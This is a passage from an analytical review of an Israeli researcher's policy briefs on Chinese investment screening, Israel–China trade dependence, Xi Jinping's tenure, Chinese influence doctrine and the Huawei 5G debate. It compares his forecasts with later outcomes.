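Ella was right about the peak in investment, but he could not have foreseen one cause of the later fall. Relations between China and Israel worsened after the Hamas attack of October 2023, when China criticised Israel and declined to condemn Hamas explicitly. The war also delayed deals. Investment had already dropped steeply before the attack, which fits his original explanation. State-owned investors, the group that concerned him most, have almost disappeared.

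The INSS researchers also differ from Ella on life sciences. They treat financial technology and some areas of life sciences as low-risk fields where Israel can encourage Chinese investment. Ella had wanted the government to consider adding parts of life sciences to the review, because the pandemic had led several countries to treat public health as a national security matter.

### Trade and dependence

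In *Trade in Goods and Services Between Israel and China*, Ella (2021) reports that trade in goods between the two countries grew from $1.07 billion in 2001 to $11.9 billion in 2020, or nearly 11 per cent of Israel's total. This compared with $40 billion for Israel's trade with the European Union and $18 billion with the United States. Trade with both fell during 2020, while trade with China rose by $690 million. The figures come from Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics and exclude diamonds and Hong Kong.

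All of that growth came from imports, which reached $7.66 billion, while Israeli exports slipped to $4.22 billion. A one-off purchase of cranes for building Israeli ports cost $198 million, more than a fifth of the rise in imports. China bought only 0.36 per cent of Israel's service exports between 2017 and 2020.

Israel's exports to China also depended heavily on Intel. In his investment study, Ella reported that electronic components made up an average of 51 per cent of these exports in 2015–2018, and that Intel's Israeli plants supplied over 80 per cent of those components. The American chipmaker therefore accounted for more than two-fifths of Israel's exports to China. A decision by Intel, or a Chinese push to make more chips at home, could cut these exports sharply.

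Ella concluded that Israel was not yet significantly dependent on China but should avoid becoming so. He cited Australia, which barred Huawei from its 5G network and called for an inquiry into the origins of the coronavirus. China responded with restrictions on Australian wine, cereals and coal. He advised Israel to sell China a wider range of goods, including medical devices and clean technology, and not to rely on China alone for strategic supplies.

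His forecasts were short-range extrapolations. In February 2021 he expected trade in 2020 to match the $11.2 billion of 2019, but it was about 6 per cent higher. In December he expected trade in 2021 to exceed the 2020 total, a safe prediction because it had already reached $10.83 billion by September. INSS's *Israel-China (Inc. HK) Trade in Commodities* gives $18.16 billion for 2021 and $21.08 billion for 2022, but these totals include Hong Kong and are not directly comparable with his.

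His warning about dependence has proved more accurate than his hopes for exports. Trade fell sharply in 2023 and recovered strongly in 2024, according to INSS's *Trends in Israel–China Trade in 2024*. It reached a record $21.7 billion in 2025, but Israeli exports to China were at their lowest since 2015. INSS now sees growing dependence on Chinese imports as a problem that the focus on investment may hide. The committee Israel set up in 2019 can do little about this dependence because it reviews investments, not purchases.

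### Why states screen advanced technology

As Ella says, Israel adopted its investment review under American pressure, but many other rich countries tightened theirs in the same years. His paper with Mark Manger, "Innovation and the Chinese Threat", examines why states screen investment in cutting-edge technology. According to Ella's CV, they presented it at two conferences in 2022, and a Princeton workshop on investment screening selected it for that October, with a special issue to follow. No published version has been found, and the paper's data, test and result do not appear to be public.

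A 2021 study by EconPol, a European network of economic research institutes, tested a similar question by following OECD and EU countries over time. Countries were more likely to adopt investment screening if they had high levels of technology or already regulated foreign investment tightly. EconPol found no evidence that more Chinese investment made adoption more likely. Governments may therefore be reacting to what they could lose rather than to how much China has already bought.

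Israel partly fits this pattern, because it has much technology to protect and the Chinese share of its foreign investment was small when it adopted screening. But comparing countries by technology and investment leaves out pressure from an ally. Ella's CV lists an early-stage paper on how screening spread to Israel, where he could examine that pressure.

### Too costly or too weak?

Some critics think screening costs too much. During preparations for the 2019 decision, Israel's finance ministry and other economic bodies feared that strict oversight would scare off investors and drive skilled people abroad. In 2016 the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had already dropped a draft government directive proposing special supervision of sales of cyber companies to foreigners, after an outcry from the industry on similar grounds. In a study of screening and cross-border deals, Eichenauer and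 Wang found no fall in deals within the EU and its free-trade partners, most of which are exempt from screening. They urge governments to weigh the economic costs against the security benefits.

Ella accepts much of this. He calls the economy a pillar of Israel's national security and warns that the committee must not needlessly damage investments vital to it. He proposes clear rules, announced in advance, so that investors know which deals will face review. These rules would reduce uncertainty, but they would not help a start-up whose only willing investor is Chinese. Ella does not estimate in either his brief or his chapter how much capital Israel might lose.

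Igor Klotsman, a *Times of Israel* blogger, thinks the system does too little. He objects that the committee's advice is not binding and that, without a clear legal framework, the basis for its decisions is unclear. Ella had pointed out the missing law in 2019, and his 2021 call to consider adding high-tech would address part of the criticism. But Ella had also suggested that the advice need not be binding.

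Adding high-tech to the list of sectors would also have little effect by itself. The committee learns only of deals that a regulator must approve and chooses to refer, and most start-ups can take foreign money without a regulator's permission. To cover them, Israel would have to require approval for such investments or make the companies report them, which is the kind of burden the finance ministry feared.

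## Briefs and press commentary on Chinese power, technology and US–China rivalry

Between 2016 and 2019 Ella also wrote shorter pieces on Chinese policy beyond trade and investment with Israel. They cover Xi Jinping's hold on power, China's aims in the Middle East and Europe, its attempts to influence foreign opinion, and the contest to build 5G mobile networks. They rely mostly on news reports, official statements and other researchers' work. Many contain a forecast that readers can now check.

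### Xi's power and China's aims abroad

The clearest misjudgment was about how long Xi would stay in power. In October 2017 the Chinese Communist Party held its five-yearly congress, which gave him a second term as leader and wrote his name into the party's constitution. Some Western researchers saw his rising status as a sign that he would stay beyond the usual two terms. Ella, Lavi and Orion (2017), in *China at the Dawn of a New Era?*, called that conclusion premature, arguing that the party's top leadership had checks and balances.

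None of the newly promoted leaders was young enough to be an obvious successor, which supported the Western reading. But Xi's close ally Wang Qishan retired at 69, in line with the party's customary age limit, and earlier presidents had taken office without the party first presenting them as heirs.

In March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's parliament, changed the state constitution so that Xi could remain president (Przychodniak 2018, *The Significance of Decisions by the 13th National People's Congress*). The congress also brought Wang back as vice-president. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023. The authors had counted 14 of the 25 members of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, as apparent supporters of Xi, so the checks their argument relied on were already weak.

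In the July 2018 INSS article *Decisions from China's National People's Congress*, Ella now treated Xi's longer term as a fact and advised Israel to reassess who held power in Beijing. He also saw indirect military risks for Israel, since China could sell advanced weapons to Israel's adversaries and compete with Israel for arms customers.

Ella and his co-authors were more cautious in their forecast about the Middle East. In the 2016 INSS chapter, *China's Middle East Policy*, they expected China to become more involved in the region, mainly economically. (INSS's website omits the fourth author, Israel Kanner.) Afterman's *China's Evolving Approach to the Middle East*, which reviews a decade of Chinese policy, supports them. He describes the policy as pragmatic and trade-oriented, with energy still the most important field but technology, consumer goods and large construction projects growing.

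Ori Sela, a historian of China at INSS, puts more weight on rivalry with the United States. In *China is not an enemy of Israel, it uses Iran against US*, Sade (2024) reports Sela's view that China is an opportunist that is neither Israel's enemy nor Iran's ally, but uses Iran and Russia to challenge American dominance. Both readings can be right, since a country can trade with everyone in a region and still exploit its conflicts. But anyone who expected mainly economic involvement would have been poorly prepared for China's mediation between Saudi Arabia and Iran in 2023, or for its stance on the Gaza war.

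Ella's predictions about Europe have proved the most accurate. In *China-Europe Relations*, Ella (2018) expected trade to keep growing while Europeans remained suspicious of China because of its ties with Russia and growing role in eastern Europe. He put the EU's imports from China at $344.6 billion in 2015. By 2018 they had reached €395 billion, according to INSS's *The Great Power Competition over 5G Communications*.

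His evidence on Russia included its joint naval exercises with China in the Mediterranean and the Baltic. He called Russia the greatest threat to Europe apart from terrorism. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, *EU-China relations in an uncertain world* (Saari, Helwig and colleagues, 2023) described China's position on the war as a "make-or-break issue" for the EU.

Ella is less clear about whether China wants a united Europe. He suggests that it does, citing the Chinese premier's hope that Greece would keep the euro and Xi's argument for Britain staying in the EU. But he also describes a strategy of divide and conquer in central and eastern Europe. In 2012 China set up the "16+1" forum with 16 countries there and offered them a $10 billion credit line for infrastructure and technology. Both could be true if China wants a single European market without a common European foreign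 policy, but Ella does not say this explicitly. The forum has given China less leverage than he feared. Lithuania left it in 2021, and Estonia and Latvia followed in 2022.

### Egypt and the Chinese model

At the 2017 congress, Xi proposed China's path to development as a model for other countries. Egyptian officials and pro-government newspapers often praised it. In *The Chinese Development Model*, Winter and Ella (2019) describe the model as two parts meant to support each other. The economic part opens markets to trade and investment, builds infrastructure, and prioritises selected regions and industries. The political part keeps one party in control of the government, the law, the army and the flow of information.

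Winter and Ella conclude that the model had so far served Egypt mainly as a public relations tool and a source of inspiration. In November 2016 President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government had begun an economic programme with the IMF that cut fuel and food subsidies. Pointing to China's success helped the government ask for patience and justify authoritarian rule. One Egyptian commentator argued that Egypt should follow China rather than democratic India. An article in the daily *al-Masry al-Youm* claimed that if China had not put down the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, it would now be dealing with a "Chinese Spring".

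Dozens of newspaper articles like these are good evidence of what the government wanted Egyptians to believe, but weaker evidence of what ministers planned, and they cannot show whether the public was convinced. Winter and Ella base their doubts about whether the model would work in Egypt on other evidence. Egypt's economy was growing by 5.5 per cent a year, compared with about 10 per cent in China during its boom, according to official Chinese figures. The IMF was urging Egypt to reduce the state's role in the economy, which is hard to combine with a centralised model. Even Chinese officials and academics had warned that other countries would struggle to copy China.

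Winter and Ella expected el-Sisi's standing to depend heavily on whether the economic strategy brought prosperity. Within weeks, protests broke out across Egypt, which they described in a second brief as el-Sisi's gravest public crisis as president. He survived it, and Haggag (2026), in *Egypt as a Middle Power*, finds that the government still bases its legitimacy on megaprojects. These projects increasingly depend on foreign money. Winter and Ella had attributed the difficulty to differences in government and in the regional and international economy. Haggag's finding suggests a more basic obstacle, that Egypt cannot pay for this kind of growth by itself.

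### The Three Warfares

China also tries to shape foreign opinion directly. In their 2019 article, Ella and Henig-Hadar analyse the Three Warfares, a doctrine that China's Central Military Commission approved in 2003. Psychological warfare tries to weaken the will of foreign politicians and commanders to act against China. Public opinion warfare, which Ella and Henig-Hadar call information warfare, targets ordinary citizens through the media. Legal warfare uses courts and legal arguments to justify China's actions, or attacks the legitimacy of a court that might rule against it.

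The South China Sea provides examples of all three. China used armed fishing boats to confuse foreign navies and built military bases on disputed islands, so that its neighbours would see resistance as increasingly pointless. Its media promoted historical accounts that supported its claims. When an international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's activity there was not in line with international law, China persuaded developing countries that depended on its trade and investment to back it publicly. It also presented itself as the true defender of international law.

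Some of this activity is covert. The authors cite a Reuters investigation that found 33 radio stations in 14 countries carrying mostly Chinese state content while posing as private businesses. They also cite a 2014 report by Czech counter-intelligence, which said Chinese agencies had built profiles of the Czech political and business elite.

Ella and Henig-Hadar accept that these efforts can fail. During a border standoff with India in 2017, China's state news agency released an English-language video mocking India's "seven sins", but it failed to turn international opinion against India. During the trade war with the United States, Chinese outlets alternated between promising to fight to the end and calling for cooperation. Ella and Henig-Hadar also thought that China, unlike Russia, mostly avoided spreading outright falsehoods about its rivals. That judgement soon looked dated, because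 in March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US army might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan.

The article attributes too much to one doctrine. It describes the Chinese army as responsible for applying the doctrine abroad, but several of its examples involve civilian bodies. The foreign ministry reportedly pressed Chinese-language media in Australia to follow Beijing's line, and the education ministry reportedly organised student demonstrations at foreign universities. These ministries may share the army's aims without following its doctrine.

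The effects are also hard to measure. Ella and Henig-Hadar report that Chinese state television has more than 40 million viewers in the United States, mostly of Chinese origin, but those viewers are not necessarily persuaded by what they watch. Their article appeared in a Hebrew collection edited by Kuperwasser and Siman-Tov, who warn in its English edition, *The Cognitive Campaign* (2019), against judging influence only by how many people a message reaches or how they respond. The English edition has chapters on Russia and Iran but leaves out Ella and Henig-Hadar's article.

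The authors thought China was unlikely to use the full doctrine against Israel, with which it had no direct conflict. But they said China could use local media, and might already be doing so, to promote the economic benefits of closer ties and play down obstacles such as American objections.

Later research supports both parts. Yellinek (2021), in *How China Learned to Harness Israel's Media and Booming Tech Scene*, found that Chinese organisations and officials adapted their messages to Israelis by using Hebrew-language media. Cook and an anonymous co-author, in *Israel*, a report for the American democracy group Freedom House, rate China's media influence efforts there as low, at 23 out of 85. They find that China had made gains in the Israeli media by 2019 but its influence appeared to have weakened by 2021, partly because of public debate about the Communist Party's activities. Ella and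 Henig-Hadar may therefore have been writing when China's influence was near its peak.

### Huawei and 5G

Segev, Ella and Orion (2019) wrote *My Way or the Huawei?*, a July 2019 INSS brief on fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, which carry data much faster than earlier ones. They argue that Israel had to accept the American demand to keep Chinese companies out of its 5G infrastructure, but that it should continue to develop ties with China in fields that did not seriously endanger its own security or its alliance with Washington.

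The United States had two concerns about Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier: spying and competition. According to a Pentagon report from April 2019, researchers had found hidden ways into devices around the world, many of them apparently linked to pressure from Chinese intelligence. Some Chinese 5G products were also more advanced than American ones.

The brief bases its advice on what Israel could lose, and leaves open whether Huawei's equipment was unsafe. In March 2019 President Trump reportedly warned Netanyahu that the United States might limit security cooperation and reduce its aid if Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, built a 5G network in Israel.

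They considered this a fairly simple choice. Israel and the United States already had similar views of cyber risk, and Washington had made its priorities plain. Israel also gave up little, since its domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, already kept Chinese companies out of communications infrastructure, according to Israeli media. Other Huawei business was harder to judge. The company had opened an office in Israel to sell equipment for solar power plants, which could reportedly give it access to data about the electricity sector.

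In the 2019 brief, Segev, Ella and Orion thought it highly unlikely that Israel's 5G networks would contain Chinese components. They recommended that if the government decided to exclude such components, it should announce the policy clearly. A year later, in *The 5G Tender in Israel and the Global Struggle against Huawei*, Segev (2020) put the chance of Chinese components being used at "almost nil", although the government had still made no official statement. In a March 2020 follow-up for INSS, Segev and Orion praised Israel for keeping Chinese technology out without insulting China in public. Ella did not co-write the follow-up, so it is unclear whether he also changed his mind.

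Segev and Orion also found that the American campaign had limited success elsewhere. Britain had barred Huawei only from the most sensitive parts of its network, while Saudi Arabia and Egypt allowed their mobile operators to install Chinese equipment. Much of Europe's existing infrastructure came from Huawei and would have been expensive to replace. Israel probably found it easier to comply because it had no such equipment to remove. Britain reversed its decision in July 2020 and ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027.

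The 2019 brief also suggested that American policy might split advanced communications into two global standards, one led by Chinese companies and the other by Western ones. Governments have since divided over which suppliers to trust, but networks on both sides still use the same international 5G specifications.

### Data laws, standards and newspaper columns

The brief on Huawei cites China's 2017 cybersecurity law as a danger because it could oblige foreign companies to hand information to the Chinese authorities. Ella's working paper with Amit Sheniak treats such laws as a source of soft power, which usually means influence through attraction rather than force or payment. Demonstrating this would require evidence that other governments copied Chinese rules because they found them useful, not because China pressed them to. Around 2022, Ella described the paper as at an early stage and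 hoped to publish it in mid-2023. No published version has been found.

The same is true of his research on technical standards, the shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. None of the publications on the University of Haifa's page is about standards.

Searches in English and Hebrew found no interviews with Ella and none of the columns he has written for *Haaretz* since 2021, so the positions he took in them cannot be described here. This is a significant gap because the columns would cover the war in Ukraine, the Gaza war and the later stages of US–China rivalry, all of which came after his INSS briefs.

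No statement by Ella about artificial intelligence has been found either, and his CV mentions machine learning only as a research method. INSS's February 2025 paper on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is by Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin.
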